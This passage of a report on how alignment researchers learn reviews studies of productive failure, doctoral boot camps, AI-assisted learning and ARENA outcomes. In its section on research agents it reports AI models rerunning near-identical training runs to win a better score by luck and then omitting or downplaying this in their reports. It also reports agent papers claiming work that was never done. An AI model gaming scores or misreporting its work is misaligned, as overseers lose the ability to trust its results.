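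The reply is reasonable, and Kapur and Bielaczyc had published the principles well before Ashman's experiments. But it could still be used to explain away any failure, especially since one of the seven features is evidence that learners produced several solutions, which depends partly on how the session went. In a fairer test, both sides would agree on the lesson and the comparison beforehand.

Researchers sympathetic to the method have also had disappointing results. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, found that merely delaying instruction did not improve conceptual understanding, and that teaching first was better for procedural fluency. Giving some learners contrasting cases, which are sets of examples meant to draw attention to important features, made no difference to the test results.

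Between 2024 and 2026, no large independent replication or newer meta-analysis comparing the two orders appears to have settled the dispute. FORRT's *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of an early study by Kapur, conducted by Kapur himself. Other groups have run many related experiments, but with varying designs.

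Trying problems before being taught probably helps older learners understand a concept if they know enough to make several sensible attempts and the teacher then discusses those attempts. It does little to help them learn procedures, so there is no reason to make trainees guess PyTorch commands before being taught them.

### Why an unguided project is different

In every comparison, the learners who struggled also received an explanation, usually within hours or days, so these results don't justify giving trainees an open research problem and letting them struggle.

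The problems were also carefully designed. Kapur and Roll recommend problems that learners can approach in several ways and make progress on in small steps, without a sudden insight or much calculation. Learners should be able to see for themselves where an idea falls short. Writing such a problem often takes two or three rounds of revision. In the striker problem, the averages and ranges were made equal to push pupils to look at how the scores are distributed. In an open research problem, nobody has arranged for the obvious methods to fail in an instructive way, and some may fail without anyone noticing.

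The scale also differs from that of a research project. Kapur's pupils struggled for 40 minutes, and Kapur and Roll advise teachers to use the method for only three to five central ideas in a semester. Even short attempts can be unpleasant. Sinha's thesis reports that students felt shame and anger during problem solving, along with surprise and interest, and that these emotions affected learning. Teachers can tell a class that frustration is normal and that the explanation will come soon, but a mentor can't promise that a project will lead to an explanation.

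Some short projects come close to productive failure. For example, a mentor who knows a good method for answering a question might let a trainee work on the question alone for two days, then explain the method by going through what the trainee did. This is much the same design as in the experiments, over a longer time. If the mentor does not know a good method, the trainee may still learn a lot, but these experiments do not provide evidence for that.

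### A session on finding a stored fact

The following untested session illustrates how a course could use productive failure to introduce activation patching. It is for trainees who know what layers and activations are but have never used patching.

The question is where a small language model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Trainees work in threes for 45 minutes. They get ready-made functions that record, display and overwrite activations, so they can spend the time on ideas instead of code. They have three prompts:

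- "The capital of France is", which the model should complete with "Paris".
- "The capital of Italy is", which it should complete with "Rome".
- "Paris Paris Paris", after which it can produce "Paris" simply by copying.

They have to invent a score for each layer and word that shows how much the answer depends on the stored fact. The copying prompt lets them check their ideas. If a score is high in much the same places when the model is only copying, that score is probably not tracking the fact. The instructor tells them at the start that several incomplete scores are better than one polished one.

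Trainees might try some of these:

| Attempt | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Measure how large the activations are | Large activations may have nothing to do with France |
| Set activations to zero and see whether "Paris" disappears | The damage may disrupt the model's processing in general |
| Train a simple classifier to read the country from the activations | The information may be present without affecting the answer |
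| Find where the activations for France and Italy differ most | A large difference may not affect the answer either |

The instructor puts the groups' scores side by side and asks what each score would be if the model did not use that place at all. The discussion should lead trainees to conclude that the test has to change the model's answer without breaking everything else. The instructor then introduces patching, which takes an activation from the France prompt and puts it in the same place in the Italy prompt. The model really produces this activation, so it should do less general damage than a zero. Finally, trainees calculate R, the share of the original preference that returns, for every layer and word.

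They will find that R is 1 at the word "France" before the first layer. The two prompts differ only in that word, so the replacement has turned one prompt into the other. The instructor can ask what this result shows about where the model stores the fact, which is nothing. Trainees who have just spent 45 minutes looking for a score that means "stored here" are ready to understand why a high R can show that information passes through a place without showing that the model stores it there.

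## Studies of how students learn to do research

Nobody can mark a research project the way a teacher marks an answer about standard deviations or light bulbs. Learning to do research also takes years, so studies of it tend to run longer than classroom experiments and seldom assign students at random.

### Boot camps for doctoral students

Many American universities offer new doctoral students boot camps of two days to two weeks, or bridge programmes of four to eight weeks. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to testing a course like ARENA. It followed 294 students starting doctorates in the life sciences at 53 US institutions, 48 of whom attended a boot camp or bridge programme in the summer before or after their first year.

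To measure research skill, Feldon and colleagues collected a proposal or report that each student had written alone, once before the doctorate began and again at the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists with doctorates scored every document independently, without knowing who had written it. For each skill, such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls or considering other explanations of the data, they gave 0 if the document did not address it, 1 for novice work, 2 for intermediate and 3 for proficient. Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotion vectors required many of the same skills.

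Feldon and colleagues also counted publications and surveyed students about their confidence, supervisors and sense of belonging. Altogether they made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a short course and students who had not. If the courses had no effect and the comparisons were independent, about six would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. Only two were significant, or four after further adjustment for students' backgrounds, and all favoured the students who had not attended. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

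The study was observational. Feldon and colleagues recruited students who were starting doctorates and later asked them whether they had attended a course. If universities sent their weaker students to boot camps, that could have hidden a real benefit. To allow for this, Feldon and colleagues adjusted for gender, ethnicity, international status and earlier research experience, and in some comparisons for the first writing sample, but they could not adjust for everything that leads a student to attend.

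The study could also have missed moderate effects. With groups of 48 and 246, a single comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect only if d is about 0.44 or more, even before correction for multiple tests. Narrow benefits would be harder still to detect. Only 26 of the 48 had received training in data analysis. If it helped them and the other 22 gained nothing, the effect on those 26 would have to be

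0.44 × 48 / 26 = 0.81

to raise the average for all 48 to 0.44. A course could improve its students' data analysis by as much as worked examples improve mathematics scores, and this study would probably not detect it.

However, the differences in the skills that the courses most often taught were mostly close to zero. Most p-values were between 0.7 and 0.9, and with these group sizes a p-value of 0.7 corresponds to a d of only about 0.06, so a large average benefit is unlikely. This conclusion does not cover programming, which 23 students had studied, because the scoring scheme for the documents had no category for it.

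Feldon and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. One is that people learn more when teaching is spread out. In a study they cite, students who took a statistics course over six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. The other is that research skills develop in a certain order. In earlier research, students made little progress in experimental design and data analysis until they could use the literature well and write testable hypotheses. If so, a course on experimental design can come too early, and alignment trainees may need to read many papers before they get much from exercises on designing evaluations.

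### The reply from The Carpentries

The Carpentries runs short workshops that teach researchers to program and manage data. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word replied for the organisation that Feldon and colleagues had pooled programmes with different aims. One course might teach statistics, another grant writing, and a third might mainly help students settle in. If the 48 students were divided between four such aims, each group would have only about a dozen, and averaging the results would make a course that achieved its own aim look ineffective.

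Word also points out that everyone in the study went on to a doctorate, which teaches much of the same material, so the students who had not attended a course could have caught up before the first measurement. A university might reasonably decide that a head start of a few months is not worth paying for. But many people who take a workshop or an alignment bootcamp will not go on to a doctorate, so comparing them with doctoral students reveals little about what they would have learned otherwise.

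Word accepts that a longer course is better when one is available, and defends short courses for narrower aims. This is sensible, but the evidence that The Carpentries' own workshops achieve those aims comes from surveys. Of 530 past learners, 77 percent said they were more confident with the tools they had studied, and 54 percent said they had made their analyses more reproducible. Learners can report their own confidence accurately, but may be wrong about whether someone else could reproduce their analysis.

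Other research on short courses has the same weakness. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners’ abilities* (Hartman, Payton and colleagues, 2025) tested a programme of online modules that each took an hour or less. The researchers who took them rated their own data skills much higher afterwards (d = 1.47 in a first group of 48 and 1.11 in a second group of 239). The study had no comparison group, and about four in ten people who received a study plan did not complete both surveys.

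Self-ratings can fall while people are learning. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* (Vu, Arruda and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that surveyed undergraduates four times during a two-year research programme. The students rated their data analysis highly after the first summer, lower at the end of the first year, and higher again at the end of the second. Perhaps they overestimated themselves until they discovered how much there was to know. People surveyed on the last day of a bootcamp may overestimate themselves in the same way.

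Four contributors to Word's reply later helped write a more cautious assessment, *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023). The paper calls Feldon's study the most extensive independent one of its kind and concedes that short courses may work much less well than people commonly think. It still aims to improve such courses, because many working scientists have no practical alternative.

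### Why medical boot camps look so much better

Medical schools also run boot camps, usually for graduates about to start work as junior surgeons. *Effects of Postgraduate Medical Education “Boot Camps” on Clinical Skills* (Blackmore, Austin and colleagues, 2014) combined 15 studies of courses lasting 4 to 160 hours. Clinical skills improved by d = 1.78 and medical knowledge by d = 2.08.

These effects are several times larger than most of those in classroom experiments, partly because of how researchers measured them. In 13 of the 15 studies, they tested the same trainees before the course and immediately after it. Someone who practises tying a surgical knot for three days will probably improve with almost any teaching. In the four studies that compared trainees' clinical skills with those of other trainees, the effect was even larger (d = 2.73), but the plausible range was wide, from 1.36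 to 4.07. Blackmore and colleagues found little information on whether the gains lasted. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a 2022 review of courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, found benefits within six months, but it was uncertain whether they lasted longer.

Even so, the courses probably did teach something, since surgical procedures suit this kind of training. Surgeons largely agree on how to insert a chest tube, and the steps vary little from patient to patient. An instructor can demonstrate them, watch a trainee perform them on a model, correct mistakes using a checklist and have the trainee try again the same afternoon.

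A checklist can remind a researcher designing an experiment to include a control, but it can't identify which control the question needs, and the next question will probably need a different one. A researcher who chooses the wrong control may not find out for months.

Alignment research requires both procedural skill and judgement. In activation patching, a trainee could probably learn the procedure of storing an activation and calculating R in a few days, with tests and feedback. Deciding whether a high R supports a claim about where the model stores a fact is closer to what Feldon's raters scored. The medical results are therefore some reason to expect a bootcamp to teach the procedure quickly, but Feldon's result is a reason to doubt that it will improve judgement much.

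### Who helps doctoral students improve

Feldon's team kept following the same students for four years. In *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019), they again scored a document each student wrote alone every year, this time on 12 skills. About 35 percent of the students improved steadily, and 13 percent got worse before they got better. The remaining half stayed level or declined slightly.

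This result is surprising because the students were doing research for a living. Part of it may be due to differences between the documents, since a dissertation proposal and a draft paper give students different chances to show a skill. Students may also have improved in ways that writing does not reveal, and Feldon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure practical laboratory skills. But if the scores are even roughly right, several years of open-ended research do not reliably improve the reasoning that goes into a paper.

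Feldon and colleagues then looked for differences between the laboratories of students who improved and those of students who did not. They surveyed students in their second year, when most had just joined a permanent laboratory, about what each kind of colleague did there. Nothing supervisors did predicted improvement. Students were more likely to improve steadily if postdocs (researchers who have finished a doctorate and usually work in a more senior scientist's laboratory) took part in laboratory discussions, with an odds ratio of 4.20 (95 percent interval 1.59 to 11.10).

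Feldon and colleagues describe such students as over four times as likely to improve, but an odds ratio exaggerates the change in probability when the outcome is common. Suppose that 20 percent of students improve steadily in laboratories where postdocs stay out of discussions. Their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.20 gives odds of 1.05, which is a probability of

1.05 / (1 + 1.05) = 0.51.

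These students would be about two and a half times as likely to improve, which is still a large difference.

Senior doctoral students also seemed to help. When they took part in discussions, junior students were more likely to move into a higher-scoring group, or stay in the highest, between the third and fourth years (odds ratio 4.50). But this estimate is uncertain because only 7 percent of students, or about 20 people, did so. Feldon and colleagues also tested many combinations of colleague and activity, and a few would probably look important by chance.

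The results on postdocs may not be causal either. Laboratories where postdocs speak up may also have a better atmosphere or attract stronger students. Having postdocs in the laboratory did not by itself predict improvement, so the explanation is less likely to be just that richer laboratories can afford them. In interviews with 82 of the students, those who valued postdocs mentioned hands-on teaching and feedback most often.

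Supervisors may still be useful despite the finding about them, because they choose the postdocs, set the research direction and decide whether the group meets at all. The amount of supervision may also vary too little between students for a survey to detect its effect.

A MATS fellow who sees a mentor for an hour a week is in a similar position to a student with a busy supervisor. If the result carries over, the fellow might learn a lot from regular discussions with people a year or two ahead, such as fellows on an extension. A programme could easily arrange this by having them discuss each other's unfinished results, while there are still decisions to debate.

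### Undergraduates in laboratories and research courses

Undergraduates usually first experience research either as apprentices in a scientist's laboratory or in a course where the whole class investigates a question that has no known answer. *Undergraduate research experiences* (Linn, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 60 studies of both.

| | Apprenticeship | Research course |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A few students, usually chosen for good grades and often already set on science | Most students who want to |
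| Guidance | Individual mentoring, often from a doctoral student or postdoc | One or a few instructors, often for 30 or more students |
| Usual length | One or more semesters | One semester or less |
| Background teaching | Depends on the mentor | Lectures and readings on the research question |

Students generally liked both, but only four of the 60 studies directly measured whether students' research skills or understanding of the science had improved. More than half relied entirely on surveys or interviews about what students thought they had learned.

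Many apprentices expected research to resemble their laboratory classes. One was used to "here is the procedure, now get to it". In their first year, apprentices mostly set up experiments and collected data, and could rarely connect the analysis to a research question. In the second year, some began to interpret findings and ask new questions. Habits such as patience and initiative started to appear only in the third semester. Students in research courses understood the concepts better than apprentices did, probably because the courses taught those concepts.

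Apprentices can spend a long time on real research without practising the parts that make it open-ended. They may follow a protocol without understanding its purpose, with little more choice than an exercise would give them and often less explanation. The same could happen to an alignment trainee who spends a summer running evaluations to someone else's specification.

Linn and colleagues conclude that mentors matter a great deal, and recommend group meetings, guided reading, weekly journals and student-written research proposals. They also report that doctoral students and postdocs mainly taught undergraduates technique, while professors were more likely to help them with scientific reasoning. This seems to conflict with Feldon's results. One possible reason is that undergraduates need so much technical help that little time remains for anything else, whereas doctoral students can follow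 a postdoc's reasoning in a discussion. The evidence also differs, since Feldon and colleagues scored the students' writing.

### Comparisons since 2015

Later studies have used better comparison groups, though few have measured research skill. *Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning* (2023) covers about 1,500 students at 19 institutions. Some took an ordinary laboratory course, some had a short research module within one, and others did research for the whole course. Whole-course research had the largest effects on experimental design and on students' plans to do more research, but most other outcomes were similar in all three groups. Students with only the short module mostly resembled those in ordinary courses.

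Vu and colleagues compared one-year and two-year versions of a research training programme in California, with 117 students in total. Students in the two-year version rated their research skills higher at the end and produced more publications and presentations, but they were no more likely to enter graduate school. The difference in output isn't surprising, because they had an extra year in which to publish. Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier study that scored research proposals by first-year graduate students. Those who had spent more semesters on research as undergraduates wrote better proposals, though this may be because keener students stayed in research longer.

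*Broadening participation* (Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), the longest follow-up, tracked the careers of 743 American undergraduates from 2005 to 2025. About half had joined one of two federal programmes, RISE and MARC, which combined research with mentoring, preparation for graduate school and financial support. Woodcock and colleagues matched them with students who were similar on 11 characteristics, including grades and how strongly they intended to become scientists.

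| Programme | Participants who completed a PhD | Matched students who did |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 20% | 10% |
| MARC, which selected honours students | 34% | 15% |

Matching on intentions deals with the most obvious objection, that the participants had already decided on a research career. But the programmes chose participants competitively, and selectors may have noticed qualities that the questionnaires didn't record. The study also can't separate the effect of doing research from the effects of money or application advice.

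*Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM* (2026) reports that 90 percent of students who took a research course were still in a science or technical subject two years later, compared with 54 percent of comparison students. A gap this wide is probably due in part to which students chose the course.

Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022) avoided this doubt by using random assignment in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, a study of one-week to six-month programmes for high-school students at an elite technical university. Students who were offered a place were more likely to graduate from an elite college and to earn a degree in a science or technical subject. This is good evidence that a short programme can change what people go on to do. It doesn't contradict Feldon's null result, because someone can gain ambition, contacts or a better college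 place without becoming more skilled at research.

### From biology laboratories to alignment research

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratory science, mostly biology. Linn and colleagues excluded computer science, and only 20 of Woodcock's 743 students were studying mathematics or computing. For training, the most important difference between laboratory science and alignment research is probably speed. A biologist may wait days or weeks for cells to grow, while an alignment trainee can run a patching experiment on a small language model in minutes.

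Faster experiments give trainees more practice, but less than the difference in running time suggests. Suppose a trainee spends two working days designing each experiment and two interpreting it. If the experiment takes ten working days to run, a twelve-week fellowship of 60 working days has room for about four cycles. If it takes a few minutes, there is room for about 15, so an experiment that runs hundreds of times faster gives the trainee less than four times as much practice. Trainees gain even less on some alignment projects, because these involve long training runs or tests with human participants.

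Apprentices took three semesters to start showing a researcher's habits, but an alignment trainee in a full-time fellowship might make similar progress in one summer. An undergraduate who does research for ten hours a week over three 15-week semesters puts in 450 hours, while a fellow who works 40 hours a week for twelve weeks puts in 480. However, Feldon's point about spacing suggests that people may learn less from hours packed closely together.

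Fast experiments also create a risk that biologists face less often. When an experiment takes three minutes, a student may be tempted to try 50 variations and keep the best-looking plot, whereas an experiment that takes three weeks gives them a strong reason to ask beforehand what each result would mean. A mentor can counter this temptation by asking the trainee to write down, before running anything, what they expect and what would change their mind.

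The findings about time are thus the least transferable. The findings about measurement should transfer well, because there is no obvious reason why people would judge their own skills more accurately in alignment than in biology. Feldon's method would also be easy to adapt. A programme could ask trainees to write a two-page research proposal on arrival and another six months after leaving, and have outside researchers score both without knowing which came first. Trainees would have to write the proposals without a language model, or the scores would partly measure the model's skill.

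## Experiments on learning technical skills with AI help

A language model can complete most of the exercises in a notebook, so a trainee can now finish the notebook without learning what it teaches. Experimenters measure how AI help affects learning by letting some people use it while they practise and then testing everyone without it.

### Learning a new Python library

The experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) closely resembles a day with a notebook. According to Anthropic's account, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. In asynchronous programming, a program switches to another job while it waits for one to finish. Each engineer got a problem description, starter code and a short explanation of the concepts, and had 35 minutes to code two features.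 One group worked without AI, while the other had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, and nobody could use AI for it.

The engineers who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who coded by hand averaged 67 percent (d = 0.74). With so few people, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance. The saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

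The gap was widest on debugging questions. Engineers without AI made more errors while coding, including errors with the Trio concepts covered in the quiz. Shen and Tamkin suspect that these engineers learned to debug by fixing their errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
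|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then gradually handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

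The 12 people who sought explanations averaged 69 percent, about the same as the engineers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33 percent. But everyone chose their own way of working, so the people who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable. The 86 percent figure comes from only two people.

The people who had the assistant fix their errors took the longest and scored the lowest. They spent plenty of time on errors, but the assistant diagnosed them. A beginner with the attention bug described earlier could do the same by pasting PyTorch's error message into the assistant. The assistant would probably correct the line immediately, and the beginner would get no practice in tracing tensor shapes.

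### Hints and answers in school mathematics

An experiment can avoid self-selection by controlling what kind of help the assistant gives. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI.

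The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that pupils did 48 percent better on practice problems with GPT Base and 127 percent better with GPT Tutor. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17 percent worse than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

GPT Tutor did not make pupils better at working alone, even though their practice results more than doubled. Good progress with an assistant is therefore weak evidence of learning, even if the assistant gives only hints. A programme that wants to know whether its trainees understand patching has to test them without an assistant.

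### Who does the thinking

AI help can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 participants took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

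The same review covers a group of trials from 2026 with 1,222 participants. AI help improved participants' work while they had it but worsened their later performance without it (d ≈ −0.42), mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an earlier trial by Fan and colleagues (2025) with 117 participants, ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to what people learned.

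The idea that people learn the steps they think through themselves is consistent with most of these results. Learners still have to apply a concept after an assistant explains it, but they may only need to copy a solution that it writes for them.

This seems to conflict with research showing that worked examples help beginners, even though they also give learners the full solution. The difference may be that someone studying a worked example only has to understand it, while someone using an assistant has a task to finish and can stop as soon as the code runs. The two engineers who generated code and then asked about it were treating the assistant's answer much like a worked example.

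Most of the support for this explanation comes from comparing people who chose to use the same assistant differently. Bastani's comparison of the two tutors is stronger evidence, but it involved school pupils, and GPT Tutor only prevented harm.

### Coding agents

Users of a chat assistant still have to put the code in the right place, but a coding agent edits the files itself, so its user mostly writes requests and reviews changes. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how this affects understanding, using the results of 54 computer science students. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. They were randomly assigned either an agent or a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of at most five lines.

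The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. For example, they had to say what a function was for, or how changing a line would affect the page. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help them.

Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of the requirements, but they had a much worse understanding of their code (d above 0.8). They did only slightly better at adding features, even though they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the starting code, the students who had used the chatbot throughout did better.

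In both groups, students who already knew more about web development understood their code better. But in the agent group, their games were no more accurate than those of students who knew less, so an instructor who marked only the finished games could not have told which students needed help.

Carefully reviewing an agent's changes may help students learn, but probably not enough to match the chatbot group. Seven students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, while six who accepted changes automatically answered 62 percent correctly. The careful reviewers knew more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

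The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64 percent, about the same as those who pasted in the requirements, which fits poorly with Shen and Tamkin's result. Perhaps students who ask for an explanation of everything are already lost, or perhaps asking for one takes less thought than asking about a single function. The groups are too small to settle the question.

These questions tested whether students understood one program straight after building it, so they don't show whether months of using an agent would make someone a worse programmer. But professional developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported changes in their habits that could have that effect. They said that with AI they spent less time reading documentation, stepping through code with a debugger and talking problems through with colleagues, and that they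 lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, so AI may have changed how they debug more than how often.

### What research agents can and cannot do

These experiments matter less if alignment researchers stop needing the skills they tested. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

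The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. They needed technical help only with a bug in the software that ran the agents. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents mostly went wrong in deciding what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up when the tests failed, and built their papers around what was left. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

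This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on different software failed in similar ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two AI models had to devise a way of training language models as good as a recent human method they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After an allowance for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

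Both models also repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned the repeats in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training, but they did not fully match it either, so inventing the idea was not the only difficulty.

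Agents given clearer goals have done much better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattering users, all of which public benchmarks already measure. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks that the agents had not trained for. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

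The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it uses their best methods and because eight hours is very little time for a person to develop a method. Even so, a trainee whose project is to raise a benchmark score now competes with agents that can try a new method every half hour.

The three experiments are compatible. In Chen's experiment, people had already decided what counted as deception and how to measure it, so an agent could tell from the score whether an idea had worked. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Epoch's task also had a score, but agents needed a new idea to raise it by much, and they could also raise it by luck.

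Newer models have since overtaken the ones all these agents used, but even the best models of December 2026 fall short on research tasks. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks from AI research. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score. This does not mean that the model is 30 percent as good as a researcher, because human experts might not get close to a perfect score either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models scored 65 percent on Epoch AI's own work, which includes planning research projects. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt.

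### Do exercises matter less or more?

One conclusion is that trainees should do fewer exercises. Kirgis's agents could do the engineering but could not judge when to abandon an approach, so a trainee who spends two months on coding notebooks is delaying learning that judgement to practise work agents can already do. ARENA's advice to be selective about exercises is consistent with this.

One could also conclude the opposite, that exercises matter more, because someone has to check the agents' work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test of nine agents on 15 open research problems each. Of the 135 submissions, 90 had papers that did not match their code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only someone who can read the code will notice the mismatch. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI help did the most harm to debugging, the skill most useful for this kind of checking.

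An experienced engineer who delegates coding to AI can draw on years of earlier practice, but a beginner may never get that practice. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the term in its title for the beginner's problem, to distinguish it from an expert's loss of skill from lack of practice. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI tools as a crutch may not develop the skills they need to use them well.

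AI could also take over some of the checking. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's experiment caught many of the important problems but listed them among minor complaints. They rejected nearly everything, and because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The case for more exercises is strongest for those that teach trainees to read code, find bugs and understand why a method works. It is weak for those that teach trainees to remember PyTorch commands, which agents rarely get wrong and trainees can look up. Writing attention by hand once still seems worthwhile, because a trainee who has never worked out the tensor shapes has little chance of noticing the attention bug in an agent's code if the code runs without an error.

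But learning to code by hand may not be enough to make someone good at checking an AI's work. None of these trials tested whether people who learn that way catch more errors in an agent's research. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking to a loss of understanding, and concludes that working with AI is a skill people can learn but don't reliably gain with seniority.

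To let trainees practise checking directly, an instructor could give them an agent's report of a new training method, with the code and the records of every run, and ask whether the improvement is real. As in Epoch's experiment, the agent would have repeated one run many times and reported the best score. Trainees who read only the report would probably believe it, but those who opened the records would find a dozen nearly identical runs and have to work out how high the best of them could score by luck alone.

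## Outcome reports from alignment training programmes

None of the learners in the experiments so far were training for alignment research. The programmes that train alignment researchers publish their own results, but these come mostly from participant surveys and lack a comparison with similar people who trained another way.

### How ARENA participants rate their progress

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills before the course and again on the last day, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table gives average ratings for the rounds in autumn 2025 (ARENA 6.0), January 2026 (ARENA 7.0) and summer 2026 (ARENA 8.0).

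| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| PyTorch | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Estimated time to learn the same material alone | 10.8 weeks | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |
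| Thought the course was too short | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Participants evidently leave feeling much more capable. Their confidence in specific tasks often rose more than their general ratings. In the summer 2026 round, confidence in building a DQN, a standard type of reinforcement learning agent, rose from 3.3 to 7.9, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves 10 for building a small transformer from scratch.

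But these ratings are a poor guide to how much the course added. Ratings rose most that summer for evaluations, yet participants thought they could have learned that week's material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Only one of the 26 chose evaluations as their favourite part. Feedback was weak, as mentioned earlier, and some participants also wanted clearer guidance on how to tell a good evaluation from a bad one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. People who get little feedback have few chances to discover their mistakes, so their confidence may rise more easily.

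Interpretability was the most popular subject, but it showed a smaller rise than reinforcement learning or evaluations. Several participants found the pace of the interpretability week too intense, and some reported getting only about halfway through the material.

People may also change how they use the scale as they learn. Someone who rates themselves 4 at the start, realises during the course that they were really a 2, and finishes at 6 will report a gain of 2 points when the real gain is 4. Participants raised this problem in autumn 2025, so ARENA began asking people at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In January 2026, about equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the summer, most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low, and two said too high. MATS saw something similar in 2023, when two fellows rated their understanding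 of the main alignment agendas a point lower at the end than at the start. A corrected first rating is still a self-rating, but a short coding task on the first and last days would measure the skill directly.

### Faster learning or learning that happens at all

The 9.6 weeks for summer 2026 is the sum of four estimates, one for each taught week, so the right comparison is with four weeks of teaching. That makes ARENA about 2.4 times as fast as studying alone, although participants were guessing how long they would have taken without the programme. For interpretability, the estimate fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over the three rounds, perhaps because participants now expect language models to help them study.

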